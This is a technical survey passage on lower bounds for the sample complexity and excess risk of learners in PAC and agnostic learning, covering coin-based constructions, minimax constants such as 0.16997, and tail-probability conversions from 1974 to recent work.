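A seventh of 7 per cent is 1 per cent, so for u ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100 every learner needs more than (d−1)/(32u) examples on some realizable distribution. The best earlier bound was of order ln(1/δ)/u + d, in which d is not divided by u. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that the result holds even for learners that have unlimited computing power or output hypotheses outside H. In the running example, the new bound gives an excess risk of only 0.00003 on 1 per cent of samples. Devroye and Lugosi later replaced the 32 with 12 and the limit on δ with 1/20.

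In the agnostic setting the sample size must grow as 1/u² instead of 1/u, because the learner has to estimate a bias even at points it has already seen. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a lower bound of order √(d/n) for the mean excess risk in 1974. Simon's *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts* (conference 1993, journal 1996) studies hypotheses that assign each object a probability of having label 1. The learner has to find this probability to within γ on all but a share ε of the objects. Simon's lower bound is of order (d(γ) − 1)/(εγ²), where d(γ) is a version of the VC dimension that counts a set of points as shattered only if the class can move the probability at each point up or down by a margin of γ, independently of the others. The factor 1/γ² appears because each point acts as a separate biased coin, and estimating its bias to within γ takes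 on the order of 1/γ² flips.

Devroye and Lugosi used a method of Patrice Assouad, which compares two patterns of signs that differ at a single point and uses the Hellinger distance to bound how much their sample distributions overlap. Their lower bound A on the mean excess risk is of order √(L*·d/n), so it depends on the best risk L* as well as on d and n. To get a tail bound from this, they used only the fact that the excess risk cannot exceed 1, which implies that it is at least A/2 with probability at least A/(2 − A). This probability shrinks with A as n grows, and they call the resulting sample size suboptimal. In the running example, A is at most about 0.00014, so the theorem guarantees an excess risk of 0.00007 on one sample in 15,000.

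The remedy is the one Ehrenfeucht and colleagues had used in the realizable setting. The excess risk in the coin problem is at most b, which is of order √(d/n). Dividing the excess risk by b gives the fraction W of wrongly guessed points, whose mean and maximum are both of constant order. Anthony and Bartlett use this to prove their Theorem 5.2.

By their inequality for one coin, the learner is wrong at a point with k flips with average probability at least

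¼·( 1 − √(1 − exp(−(k+1)b²/(1−b²))) ),

where k + 1 takes care of odd k. The number of flips varies from point to point, but its mean is ν and the expression is convex in k. By Jensen's inequality, the average over k is at least the value at k = ν. This value is at least 1/8 as long as

(ν+1)·b²/(1−b²) ≤ ln(4/3),

which for large ν means a bias of at most about 0.54/√ν.

The mean of W over patterns and samples is then at least 1/8, so for some pattern the mean over samples is at least 1/8. If W exceeds 7/64 with probability p for that pattern, its mean is at most p + (1−p)·7/64, so p is at least 1/57. On the corresponding distribution, the excess risk is therefore above 7b/64 with probability greater than 1/64. Inserting the largest permitted b gives a threshold of about 1/√(291·ν). The theorem has 320 instead of 291 to cover small ν as well, where the terms ν + 1 and 1 − b² matter.

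In the form that Kontorovich and Pinelis give it, the theorem holds for ν ≥ 12.8, every class of VC dimension d and every learner. Some distribution satisfies

P( excess risk > 1/√(320·ν) ) ≥ 1/64.

The condition on ν ensures that the threshold is at most 1/64. The theorem implies that a learner needs at least d/(320·u²) examples when u and δ are below 1/64. Kontorovich and Pinelis describe the theorem's constants as apparently the best known before their work.

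For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the threshold is 0.0018. The corresponding coins have a bias of 0.016, so a thousand flips at a point produce on average 508 of one label and 492 of the other. The majority vote at a given point is wrong about 30 per cent of the time, whereas the proof uses only a lower bound of 1/8. An excess risk above 0.0018 requires wrong guesses at two or more of the ten points. For ERM this happens on about 86 per cent of samples, far more than the one in 64 that the theorem guarantees.

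### A textbook constant that was too good

*Understanding Machine Learning* has a shorter proof for the same family of distributions. At each point, the average probability of a wrong guess is at least ½·(1 − √(2b²ν)), which is at least 1/4 when ν ≤ 1/(8b²). The mean of W is then at least 1/4, so W exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/8. Setting b = 8u shows that, with fewer than d/(512·u²) examples, for every learner there is a distribution on which its excess risk is at least u with probability at least 1/8.

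The heading of that proof gives a requirement of 8d/u², which is 4,096 times as large as the proof supports. Kontorovich and Pinelis traced the discrepancy to a mistake in the calculation and found that the proof yields d/(512u²). Setting b to u/8 instead of 8u in d/(8b²) gives 8d/u². In the online edition of the book, the last line of the proof has the correct 512, but the heading still has 8.

A class with two hypotheses, which has d = 1, shows that the larger figure is wrong. If the hypotheses differ in risk by u, ERM can choose the worse one only if that hypothesis makes no more errors on the sample than the better one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−nu²/2). With n = 8/u² examples the bound is 1.8 per cent, below the one in eight that the heading implies.

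The corrected result compares well with the 1999 theorem. Its threshold in the running example is lower, 0.0014 instead of 0.0018, but every learner exceeds it on an eighth of the samples instead of a sixty-fourth. The corrected result also covers the failure probability of 5 per cent, which the 1999 theorem does not.

| Lower bound for every learner (d = 10, n = 10,000) | Excess risk from coins at d points | Share of samples | Excess risk from one coin for the same share |
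| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devroye and Lugosi, 1995 | 0.00007 | 1 in 15,000 | 0.038 |
| Anthony and Bartlett, 1999 | 0.0018 | 1 in 64 | 0.022 |
| *Understanding Machine Learning*, corrected | 0.0014 | 1 in 8 | 0.012 |

At d = 10 the single coin gives a much larger threshold than any of the theorems that use the VC dimension. The 1999 theorem gives a larger one only when d is above about 1,480, and the corrected textbook bound only when d is above about 680. These dimensions are high because the proofs lose large constant factors, especially in the step from the mean to the tail.

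### Upper and lower bounds together

A learner must meet both the single-coin and d-coin requirements, so it needs at least the average of the two sample sizes. For small u and δ, this average is at least a constant multiple of (d + ln(1/δ))/u². Long's upper bound for ERM has the same form, so no learner can improve on ERM's worst-case sample size by more than a constant factor. Mathiasen and colleagues give a current form of the lower bound that also includes L*.

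For the part that depends on d, the upper bound shows that 27·d/u² examples suffice, and the theorem of 1999 shows that at least d/(320·u²) are needed. These differ by a factor of 8,640, which corresponds to a factor of 93 in the excess risk at a given sample size. The gap is smaller in the running example because other arguments give tighter bounds there. At a failure probability of 5 per cent, the best upper bound so far is 0.15 and the best lower bound, from one coin, is 0.0164.

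The lower bound also shows that a finite VC dimension is necessary for learning. Suppose H shatters sets of every size, as does the class of rules that predict by the sign of sin(tx). For any sample size n of at least 13, we can choose a shattered set of about n/13 points and place the coins there. For every learner, some distribution then gives an excess risk of about 1/64 or more with probability at least 1/64. This bound does not shrink as n grows, because the shattered set grows with n.

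Even for finite d, the bad distribution depends on the sample size. The ten coins that are hard to learn at n = 10,000 become easy with a million examples, where the probability that ERM gets any of them wrong is less than two in a million. The problem stays hard as n grows only if the bias shrinks like 1/√n. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, point out that the worst distributions in Devroye and Lugosi's proof have labels arbitrarily close to fair coin flips, and they therefore consider the worst case over all distributions too pessimistic a standard.

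## The exact average excess risk in the hardest case, 2009 to 2019

The coin arguments of the 1990s gave the right order for the mean excess risk, √(d/n), but their constants were far too small. Anthony and Bartlett's theorem implies only that every learner has a mean excess risk of at least 0.00087√(d/n) on some distribution. Audibert's *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (2009) raised the constant to 0.125. In 2019, Kontorovich and Pinelis published the constant's exact limit, 0.16997, for the easiest class to learn of each VC dimension.

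Both results concern the minimax mean excess risk, which is the mean excess risk of the best learner on the distribution that is worst for it.

### Audibert's constant, 0.125

Audibert also uses d equally likely points, each with a coin of bias +b or −b. The improvement comes from a sharper estimate of how hard it is to tell the two signs apart. If both signs are equally likely beforehand and the learner sees k flips, it guesses wrong with probability at least

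½·( 1 − √(1 − (1−b²)ᵏ) ) ≥ ½·( 1 − b√k ).

The number of flips at a point is random with mean ν. Since √k is a concave function of k, its mean is at most √ν, so we may replace √k by √ν. A wrong guess at every point would cost b, and the mean excess risk is therefore at least

(b/2)·( 1 − b√ν ).

The best choice is b = 1/(2√ν), which gives 1/(8√ν), or 0.125/√ν. For d = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.0040, whereas the 1999 theorem gives 0.00003.

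A bias cannot exceed 1, so the choice b = 1/(2√ν) requires ν ≥ 1/4. Audibert left this condition out of the article and added it in a corrigendum. The bound needs some such condition because a learner that guesses the labels of the d points by fair coin flips has a mean excess risk of at most 1/2, while 0.125/√ν exceeds 1/2 when ν < 1/16. Kontorovich and Pinelis later showed that the bound holds for ν ≥ 3/41, which is slightly more than 1/16.

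A longer report by Audibert with the same title replaces the estimate of the guessing error with a normal approximation, which raises the constant to about 0.170 in the limit of large ν. It was still possible that another family of distributions would give a larger constant, or that ERM was worse than the best learner by a fixed factor.

### The easiest class of each VC dimension

Any class H of VC dimension d shatters some set of d points. Restricting the distributions to these points cannot increase the learner's worst-case mean excess risk. H produces all 2ᵈ labellings of the points, so the restricted problem is the same as for the class of all labellings of d points. The minimax mean excess risk of H is therefore at least that of the class of all labellings. That class itself has VC dimension d, so it is the easiest such class, and its minimax risk is the best lower bound that holds for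 all of them.

In a distribution on d points, each point x has probability pₓ, and its label is 1 with probability (1+βₓ)/2, where the bias βₓ lies between −1 and 1. A classifier that predicts the less likely label at x adds pₓ·|βₓ| to its excess risk.

ERM again takes a majority vote at each point, so ERM rules differ only at points where the vote is tied or there are no examples.

### A voting rule that no learner can beat

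Kontorovich and Pinelis single out one of these rules. It predicts the majority label at each point that has one. If the vote is tied, it predicts the label of the first training example at that point. If the point has no training examples, it picks a label by a fair coin flip.

A learner's worst case depends on how it breaks ties. Suppose a point has two training examples and a coin of bias 0.5, so each vote is right with probability 0.75. The votes tie with probability 0.375. A rule that predicts 1 at every tie is wrong with probability 0.06 if 1 is the more likely label, but with probability 0.44 if 0 is. If the first vote breaks the tie instead, the rule is wrong with probability 0.25 in both cases, because the first of two opposite votes is equally likely to be right or wrong.

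The coin flip at empty points serves the same purpose. With no data, a learner that always predicts 1 has an excess risk of 1 if every label is 0, while a learner that flips a coin has a mean excess risk of at most 1/2 on every distribution.

The proof that no learner has a smaller worst-case mean uses two properties of the voting rule. The probabilities pₓ and the bias sizes |βₓ| are held fixed, while the signs of the biases range over all 2ᵈ patterns.

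- If the signs come from independent fair coin flips, the voting rule has the smallest average risk of all learners, as in the earlier coin arguments. At a tie both labels are equally probable, so either choice is as good.
- The voting rule has the same mean excess risk for every pattern of signs. Exchanging the labels 0 and 1 at a point also exchanges the rule's predictions there.

For the voting rule, the worst pattern is therefore no worse than the average one, and

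worst case of the voting rule = average of the voting rule ≤ average of any learner ≤ worst case of any learner.

This holds for all probabilities and bias sizes, including the least favourable ones. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem and a symmetry argument would give the same conclusion, but the direct proof shows which rule is optimal.

### How often k votes are wrong

Let bayes(k, b) be the probability that the voting rule predicts the less likely label at a point with k training examples and a coin of bias b. The name comes from Bayes rules, which are rules with the smallest average risk when the unknown quantities are themselves random. Kontorovich and Pinelis's exact formula for the minimax mean excess risk of the easiest class is the maximum of

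Σ pₓ·bₓ·E bayes(Nₓ, bₓ)

over all probabilities pₓ and all biases bₓ between 0 and 1. Here Nₓ is the number of training examples at x, which has a binomial distribution with mean n·pₓ.

The first values are

bayes(0, b) = 1/2,

bayes(1, b) = (1 − b)/2,

bayes(3, b) = ½·( 1 − (3b − b³)/2 ).

There is a similar expression for every odd number of votes, k = 2i + 1. If we raise b slightly, each vote becomes slightly more likely to be right, but this matters only if that vote decides the outcome. A vote is decisive when the other 2i are evenly split, which has probability C(2i,i)·((1−b²)/4)ⁱ. At b = 1 the majority is never wrong. Adding up the changes between b and 1, one finds

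bayes(2i+1, b) = ½·(2i+1)·C(2i,i)/4ⁱ · ∫ (1−v²)ⁱ dv, over v from b to 1.

An additional vote is useless if it makes the total even. With 2i + 1 votes there is always a majority. One more vote can strengthen it, weaken it or produce a tie, but cannot reverse it. After a tie both labels are equally probable, so the learner loses nothing by keeping the label that was ahead before. It could thus have ignored the last vote altogether, and

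bayes(2i+2, b) = bayes(2i+1, b).

Kontorovich and Pinelis call this identity "curious, and useful". For b = 0.6, the error probabilities with 0 to 7 votes are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.104, 0.104, 0.058, 0.058 and 0.033.

The function bayes was already implicit in a 2015 article by Berend and Kontorovich on the naive Bayes classifier. They bounded it with Pinsker's inequality, a general bound on how far apart two distributions can be, which does not give the best possible constant.

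### A lower bound in terms of ν alone

For a lower bound we may choose any distribution, so we give all d points probability 1/d and the same bias size b. The formula then becomes b·E bayes(N, b), where N is binomial with mean ν = n/d. For small samples, a computer can maximise this over b. The maximum times √ν is 0.1676 for n = 5 and d = 2, 0.1697 for n = 50 and d = 2, and 0.1747 for n = 50 and d = 20. The last value is above the limit of 0.16997, so the constant does not always approach its limit from below.

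To get a bound that depends only on ν, we want to replace the random number N with its mean. Jensen's inequality allows this for convex functions, but bayes(k, b) is not convex in k, because it stays level from k = 1 to k = 2 and then drops.

The remedy is to use only the values at k = 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on, and join them by straight lines. These values fall by smaller and smaller amounts per vote, so the curve is convex. To prove this for three successive odd numbers of votes, Kontorovich and Pinelis compare the error probability for the middle number with the average for the other two. The difference is zero at b = 0 and b = 1. Between them, as b increases, it first moves away from zero and then back, so it never changes sign.

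The curve agrees with bayes(k, b) at k = 0 and at odd k, and lies below it at positive even k. So E bayes(N, b) is at least the mean height of the curve at N. By Jensen's inequality, this mean is at least the curve's height at ν. Multiplying the height at ν by b and maximising over b gives a lower bound on the minimax mean excess risk for every class with ratio ν.

For ν up to 1, the curve is the line from 1/2 at k = 0 to (1−b)/2 at k = 1, and we maximise (b/2)·(1 − νb).

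- For ν ≤ 1/2 the best choice is b = 1, and the bound is (1−ν)/2. Most points then have no training examples. Noise in the labels would only make a wrong guess cheaper, so the hard distributions have none.
- For ν between 1/2 and 1 the best choice is b = 1/(2ν), and the bound is 1/(8ν).

At ν = 3 the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The height of the curve is bayes(3, b), so we maximise

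(b/2)·( 1 − (3b − b³)/2 ) = b/2 − 3b²/4 + b⁴/4.

Setting the derivative to zero gives b³ − 3b/2 + 1/2 = 0, which factorises as

(b − 1)·(b² + b − 1/2) = 0.

The expression is zero at b = 1, because all three votes are then correct. The maximum is at the positive root of the other factor, b = (√3 − 1)/2 = 0.366, and its value is (6√3 − 9)/16 = 0.0870. With three examples per unit of VC dimension, every learner therefore has a mean excess risk of at least 0.087 on some distribution. Audibert's bound gives 0.072.

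For larger ν the polynomials become unwieldy. Kontorovich and Pinelis therefore replace the integral for bayes(2i+1, b) with a normal probability and a small correction. For ν ≥ 3, with i the whole part of (ν−1)/2, the minimax mean excess risk is at least

(0.3759/√ν)·( 1 − 0.5478·((i+1)/i)¹ᐟ⁸·exp(0.0942/ν) ).

Both correction factors tend to 1 as ν grows, so the expression approaches 0.16997/√ν. In the table comparing the bounds, the first three rows use the curve itself and the other two use this formula.

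| ν = n/d | 0.125/√ν | Bound from the convex curve | The same, multiplied by √ν |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.087 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| 50 | 0.0177 | 0.0238 | 0.1685 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0054 | 0.1699 |

### The limit, 0.16997

For large ν, we can find the hardest bias by writing b = z/√ν. By the normal approximation for a single coin, the majority of ν votes is wrong about as often as a standard normal variable Z exceeds z. The number of votes itself varies, but by a fraction of only about 1/√ν, which does not affect the limit. In terms of the error function erf, for which P(|Z| ≤ z) = erf(z/√2), the probability of a wrong majority is

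P(Z > z) = ½·( 1 − erf(z/√2) ).

A wrong majority at every point would cost b = z/√ν, so the mean excess risk is about

(1/√ν) · (z/2)·( 1 − erf(z/√2) ).

With a larger z, each wrong prediction adds more to the excess risk, but wrong predictions are less frequent. The two effects balance where P(Z > z) equals z times the normal density at z, which happens at z = 0.75179. The factor multiplying 1/√ν is then 0.16997.

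In the running example, the hardest bias is 0.0238. A thousand flips at a point produce on average 512 of one label and 488 of the other. The majority label is wrong in 22.6 per cent of samples, so the mean excess risk is 0.0238 × 0.226 = 0.0054.

Audibert's two constants come from the same calculation with cruder estimates of the error probability. The estimate ½·(1 − z) gives a maximum of 0.125. Without the simplification to b√k, the estimate is ½·(1 − √(1 − exp(−z²))), which gives a maximum of 0.135. The normal probability gives a maximum of 0.170.

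### Why no distribution on d points is harder

The lower bound used equal probabilities and equal biases. To show that 0.16997 is exact for the easiest class, Kontorovich and Pinelis had to prove that no distribution with unequal probabilities or biases gives a larger average excess risk.

They first show that for k votes and any bias, b·bayes(k, b) is at most about 0.16997/√k when k is large. This is the normal calculation again, with an upper bound on the integral in place of a lower one. A point of probability pₓ receives about n·pₓ examples, so its share of the mean excess risk is at most about

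pₓ · 0.16997/√(n·pₓ) = 0.16997·√(pₓ/n).

Adding up the shares gives a sum of the square roots √pₓ. Since the d probabilities add up to 1, this sum is at most √d, which it reaches when the probabilities are all equal, so the total is at most about 0.16997·√(d/n). Samples in which some points get far fewer examples than expected need separate treatment, but they contribute only a term of order d/n, which is negligible compared with √(d/n) when ν is large.

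The same holds for every ERM rule, however it breaks ties. At worst a rule breaks every tie wrongly, while the voting rule breaks half of them wrongly. With k votes of bias b, the probability of a tie is at most of order exp(−kb²/2)/√k. A wrong choice adds b to the excess risk at that point, so the product of the two is at most of order 1/k. Bad tie-breaking therefore adds at most order 1/ν to the mean excess risk. With ten equally likely points and 10,000 examples, it adds about 0.0001 to the 0.0054.

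On the easiest class, then, the ratio of ERM's worst-case mean excess risk to that of the best learner tends to 1 as ν grows.

Even here, the upper bounds from uniform deviations cannot reach this constant. If the labels at all d points are fair coin flips, every hypothesis has the same risk and the excess risk of ERM is zero. But the mean of sup (R(h) − Rₙ(h)), where the chaining argument starts, is about 0.40·√(d/n), because some hypothesis agrees with the chance majority at every point. In the running example this mean is 0.0126, more than twice the largest mean excess risk that ERM can have on ten points.

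### The hardest class

For a given class of VC dimension d, such as half-spaces in nine dimensions, 0.16997·√(d/n) is only a lower bound on the minimax risk when ν is large. It does not limit the risk of ERM on a class that is richer than all labellings of d points. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, every class has a distribution on which the mean excess risk is at least 0.0054, and the best upper bound for ERM that holds for all classes is still 0.126, from Massart's lemma.

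Kontorovich and Pinelis deduce from the log-free tail bound that the corresponding constant is finite for the hardest class of each dimension. They add that calculating it exactly "seems to be beyond the reach of current methods". In 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues determined the minimax excess risk at every fixed L*, but only up to universal constants, so their result does not give the constant's exact value either.

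A small example shows that the constant for ERM on the hardest class is above 0.17. Let H consist of three hypotheses on three equally likely points, where each hypothesis predicts 1 at a different point and 0 at the other two. No hypothesis predicts 1 at two points, so d = 1. One point, chosen at random, has its labels drawn from a coin of bias +b, and the other two have theirs drawn from coins of bias −b. The best hypothesis predicts 1 at the chosen point. Each of the others predicts the less likely label at two points, so its excess risk is 2b/3.

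ERM picks the point where ones outnumber zeros by the most. By symmetry, no other learner that has to return a member of H does better on average. The hardest bias is about 1/√n. By the normal approximation, ERM then picks the wrong point on about 32 per cent of samples, which gives a mean excess risk of 0.215/√n. (A learner that may leave H can hedge by predicting 0 at all three points, which costs only b/3.)

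Combining d such groups of three points, with one choice in each group, gives a class of VC dimension d on which the mean excess risk of ERM reaches about 0.215·√(d/n), or 0.0068 in the running example. Together with the chaining bound, this means that the constant multiplying √(d/n) for ERM on the hardest class is between 0.215 and 5.

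## From average to tail: the improved lower bounds of 2019 and their limits

A lower bound on the mean, such as the 0.0054 in the running example, does not by itself determine how often a learner does badly. Kontorovich and Pinelis therefore added a tail bound to their 2019 article. This bound relies on the excess risk in the coin problem never exceeding the bias b.

### From the mean to a probability

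Let X be a random quantity that never exceeds b, and let ε be a threshold below b. Write 1{X > ε} for the quantity that is 1 when X > ε and 0 otherwise. Then

X − ε ≤ (b − ε)·1{X > ε}.

If X is at most ε, the left side is at most zero. If X is larger, the left side is at most b − ε because X cannot exceed b. Taking means on both sides and dividing by b − ε, we get

P( X > ε ) ≥ (E X − ε)/(b − ε).

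This is Markov's inequality applied to b − X, and *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) calls it the reverse Markov inequality. In its example, the maximum mark in an exam is 100 and the average is 75, so at most half of the students can have 50 or less.

The result depends heavily on the cap b. With a cap of 1, a mean of 0.0054 would guarantee an excess risk above 0.0018 on only 0.4 per cent of samples. In the coin problem, the cap is the bias b. Both b and the mean are of order 1/√ν, so the inequality gives a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

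Anthony and Bartlett had already used this step in 1999, but with a much weaker estimate of the mean.

### Choosing the bias for a given threshold

Let the threshold be ε = w/√ν and the bias b = z/√ν, and let q be the probability that the majority vote at a point is wrong. The mean excess risk is b·q for the best learner and at least this for any other, when we average over all patterns of signs. Inserting this mean, we can cancel √ν and find that, for some pattern of signs,

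P( excess risk > w/√ν ) ≥ (z·q − w)/(z − w).

We can choose z for each threshold w. When w is low, the best z is small, because the votes should be wrong as often as possible. As w approaches 0.16997, the maximum of z·q for large ν, the best z approaches 0.752, where that maximum occurs.

For finite ν, Kontorovich and Pinelis use their lower bound on q from the convex curve. If the theorem is to hold for all ν ≥ ν₀, the bound is

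q ≥ ½·( 1 − κ·erf(z/√2) ), with κ = ((i+1)/i)¹ᐟ⁸·exp(z²/(6ν₀)),

where i is the whole part of (ν₀ − 1)/2. The factor κ corrects for the difference between the binomial and the normal distribution. It is slightly above 1 and would be smaller for larger ν, so it is safe to compute it at ν₀.

For the threshold of the 1999 theorem, w = 1/√320 = 0.0559, they choose z = 0.331. The old condition ν ≥ 12.8 gives i = 5, and the rest is arithmetic:

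- κ = 1.0231 × 1.0014 = 1.0245.
- erf(0.331/√2) = 0.2594, so q is at least ½·(1 − 0.2657) = 0.3671.
- The probability is at least (0.331 × 0.3671 − 0.0559)/(0.331 − 0.0559) = 0.0656/0.2751 = 0.2385.

The theorem states this as 0.238, about fifteen times the previous 1/64. It also gives a second bound, which keeps the probability at 1/64 and raises the threshold. Both bounds have versions for ν ≥ 3.

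| Condition | Every learner's excess risk exceeds | with probability at least | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ν ≥ 12.8 (1999 theorem) | 1/√(320·ν) | 1/64 | – |
| ν ≥ 12.8 | 1/√(320·ν) | 0.238 | 0.331 |
| ν ≥ 12.8 | 1/√(41.3·ν) | 1/64 | 0.681 |
| ν ≥ 3 | 1/√(320·ν) | 0.227 | 0.320 |
| ν ≥ 3 | 1/√(49.6·ν) | 1/64 | 0.601 |

In the running example, every learner has excess risk above 0.0018 with probability 0.238 on some distribution, and above 0.0049 with probability 1/64. Evaluating the formula at ν = 1,000 instead of 12.8 only raises 0.238 to 0.242 and 0.0049 to 0.0051.

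The theorem narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds. For the part of the sample size that depends on d, 27·d/u² examples are enough and at least d/(41.3·u²) are necessary. At a given sample size, the corresponding excess risks now differ by a factor of 33 instead of 93.

### What the conversion cannot give

The probability (z·q − w)/(z − w) is never larger than q, which is at most 1/2 because a majority vote is wrong at most half the time. The method therefore cannot show that a learner does badly on more than half of the samples, however low the threshold. Even at a tenth of the old threshold, 0.00018 in the running example, it gives a probability of only 0.43.

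The threshold must also be below the mean, or the right-hand side is negative. For large ν this means w < 0.16997, so the method cannot reduce the constant 320 below 1/0.16997² ≈ 34.6. If the probability must be at least 1/64, the smallest constant the method can give is about 38.6.

For the same reason, the threshold hardly grows as the probability falls. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the method gives 0.0045 for a probability of 5 per cent and can never give more than 0.0054. The one-coin argument gives 0.0164 at 5 per cent and 0.031 at 0.1 per cent. The ln(1/δ) term in the sample size therefore has to come from that argument.

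To see how much the conversion loses, we can compare it with the exact tail probability of the best learner on the same coins.

### The exact tail for d = 1

For d = 1, ν equals n and there is only one coin. We can give it a bias barely above the threshold w/√n, so that the learner exceeds the threshold exactly when its guess is wrong. For large n, the best learner guesses wrong with probability

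P(Z > w) = ½·( 1 − erf(w/√2) ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. At w = 1/√320 this is 0.478, twice the theorem's 0.238.

For the class of both labellings of a single point, 0.478 is the best possible lower bound. The voting rule's excess error exceeds the threshold only if the bias does and the vote is wrong, and a larger bias makes a wrong vote less likely. A theorem that covers every d therefore cannot give a probability above 0.478 at this threshold.

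The conversion is inaccurate here because it is sharp only for a quantity whose values are ε and b, and with one coin the excess risk is either 0 or b. The conversion in effect counts a loss of ε on the samples where the learner loses nothing. Compensating for this requires a bias about six times the threshold. At that bias the vote is wrong only 37 per cent of the time, and counting the extra loss lowers the guarantee to 24 per cent.

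The difference is much larger for rare events. One coin reaches a probability of 1/64 at w = 2.154, so for d = 1 we could replace the constant 41.3 with 0.22, which raises the threshold by a factor of nearly 14.

### The exact tail for several coins

With d equally likely points, the excess risk is b·K/d, where K is the number of points at which the learner guesses wrong. When the signs are random, the learner again faces d separate one-coin problems, and a majority vote is the best choice in each, whatever happens at the other points. Majority voting therefore minimises the probability that K exceeds k, for every k. By symmetry, K has the same distribution under majority voting for every pattern of signs.

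The same argument works for unequal probabilities and biases. On the class of all labellings of d points, the voting rule therefore has the smallest worst-case tail probability at every threshold and the smallest worst-case mean.

When ν is large, every point has close to ν examples, and K is approximately binomial: the number of wrong votes among d independent votes that are each wrong with probability q = P(Z > z). On the distribution that is worst for it, every learner then has a tail probability of at least

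P( excess risk > w/√ν ) ≈ P( K > d·w/z ).

In the running example, with a bias slightly above 0.0177, a single wrong vote adds more than 0.0018 to the excess error. Each vote is wrong with probability 0.288, so at least one of the ten is wrong with probability 1 − 0.712¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The theorem guarantees a probability of 23.8 per cent of exceeding the same threshold. For the threshold 0.0049, a bias of 0.0246 is better. Two wrong votes are enough to exceed that threshold, and at least two are wrong on about 68 per cent of samples instead of one in 64.

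The next table gives these probabilities for other VC dimensions, in the limit of large n. The points are equally likely and have equal biases, and for each entry we choose the bias that makes the probability largest.

| VC dimension d | Probability of exceeding 1/√(320·ν) | Probability of exceeding 1/√(41.3·ν) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 theorem, any d | 0.238 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
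| 5 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.93 |

The probabilities in the last column do not rise steadily, because K is a whole number and a threshold may fall just above or just below the error that k wrong votes add.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the calculation also shows that for every learner, there is a distribution on which its excess error exceeds 0.0062 on half of the samples. This level is above the largest mean, 0.0054, so no bound derived from the mean through the reverse Markov inequality can reach it. For the level exceeded on 5 per cent of samples, however, ten equally likely coins give only 0.0131, and the single coin still gives the better lower bound, 0.0164.

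### Many coins: the tail becomes a step

As d grows, the fraction K/d settles near its mean q. Its variance is q(1 − q)/d, so if w is below z·q, Chebyshev's inequality gives

P( K/d ≤ w/z ) ≤ q(1 − q)/( d·(q − w/z)² ).

The right side tends to zero. For d = 1,000 and the theorem's choices of w = 0.0559 and z = 0.331, it is 0.006. So, on the same distributions for which the theorem guarantees a probability of 0.238, every learner has some pattern of signs for which its excess risk is above the threshold on more than 99 per cent of samples. With z = 0.752, the same reasoning works for every w below 0.16997.

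For every w above 0.16997, the probability that the voting rule's excess risk exceeds w/√ν instead tends to zero as d and ν both grow, at least on the class of all labellings of d points. This holds for any distribution over these points, because the excess risk varies little around its mean. A point of probability pₓ and bias bₓ contributes at most pₓ²·bₓ²·P(wrong vote) to the variance of the excess risk. With about n·pₓ examples at the point, bₓ²·P(wrong vote) is at most of order 1/(n·pₓ), so the contribution is at most of order pₓ/n. The covariances between points are never positive, because an additional example at one point leaves one fewer for the others. Summing over the points gives a standard deviation at most of order 1/√n, which is small compared with √(d/n) when d is large.

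So no theorem that covers all classes and all VC dimensions can have a constant below 34.6, whatever fixed probability it uses. The constant 41.3 is close to this limit, since the corresponding thresholds differ by only 9 per cent. When d is large, almost all of the conversion's loss is in the probability.

A later result on binomial variables recovers much of it for every d. Pinelis (2021), in *Best lower bound on the probability of a binomial exceeding its expectation*, proved that a binomial variable exceeds its mean with probability at least 1/4 if the mean is at least ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 and the success probability is below 1. Neither constant can be improved. For example, the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin exceeds its mean of one only if both tosses come up heads, which has probability exactly 1/4.

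At the hardest bias, z = 0.752, each vote is wrong with probability 0.226, so the mean of K is at least 0.452 when d ≥ 2, and the result applies. When d = 1, a bias just above 0.16997 makes the vote wrong with probability 0.43. So for each fixed d and large n, every learner has some distribution on which its excess risk is above 0.16997/√ν with probability about 1/4 or more. Both the threshold and the probability are higher than in the theorem's version with 41.3 and 1/64, though the theorem also covers small ν.

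### Work since 2019

Later work has focused more on general methods and the role of L* than on these constants. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, study the smallest threshold that any procedure can guarantee with probability 1 − δ, which they call the minimax quantile. They show why expected error can be misleading, using the example of estimating the mean of a distribution with variance σ² from n observations. The sample average has the best possible worst-case mean squared error, σ²/n. But for each small δ there is a distribution on which its squared error exceeds σ²/(e·n·δ) with probability at least δ, whereas another estimator keeps the error below a constant times σ²·ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. Majority voting on d points is optimal at every threshold, so it doesn't have this weakness.

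They also prove a general version of the conversion. Applied to the coin problem, it gives

(mean − ε)/(b + ε)

instead of (mean − ε)/(b − ε). The plus sign allows for estimators that return something outside the family of hard cases, which cannot happen here because every labelling of the d points belongs to the family. At the theorem's bias and threshold, the general version gives 0.17 where Kontorovich and Pinelis have 0.238.

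Another of their results raises the probability in a lower bound to any level below 1/2. If a procedure fails on a share x of samples, one can run it on three separate samples and return an output that is close to at least one of the others. This fails only if at least two of the runs fail, which has probability x³ + 3x²(1 − x). Each round triples the number of examples and doubles the permitted error. A lower bound at a small failure probability therefore implies one at a larger probability, with a lower threshold. Raising the 1999 probability of 1/64 to 0.238 takes three rounds, which multiply the constant 320 by 12³, to about 553,000. The method is useful when only the order of the bound matters, but the direct calculation of 2019 reaches the same probability without lowering the threshold.

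Mathiasen and colleagues give a lower bound that covers every δ but leaves the constant unspecified. They note that its exact form does not appear in the books and articles of the 1990s, but follows from the constructions in them if one tracks the cap on the excess risk. For ERM and other proper learners, *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) gives a larger lower bound when L* is small, with a failure probability of 1/16.

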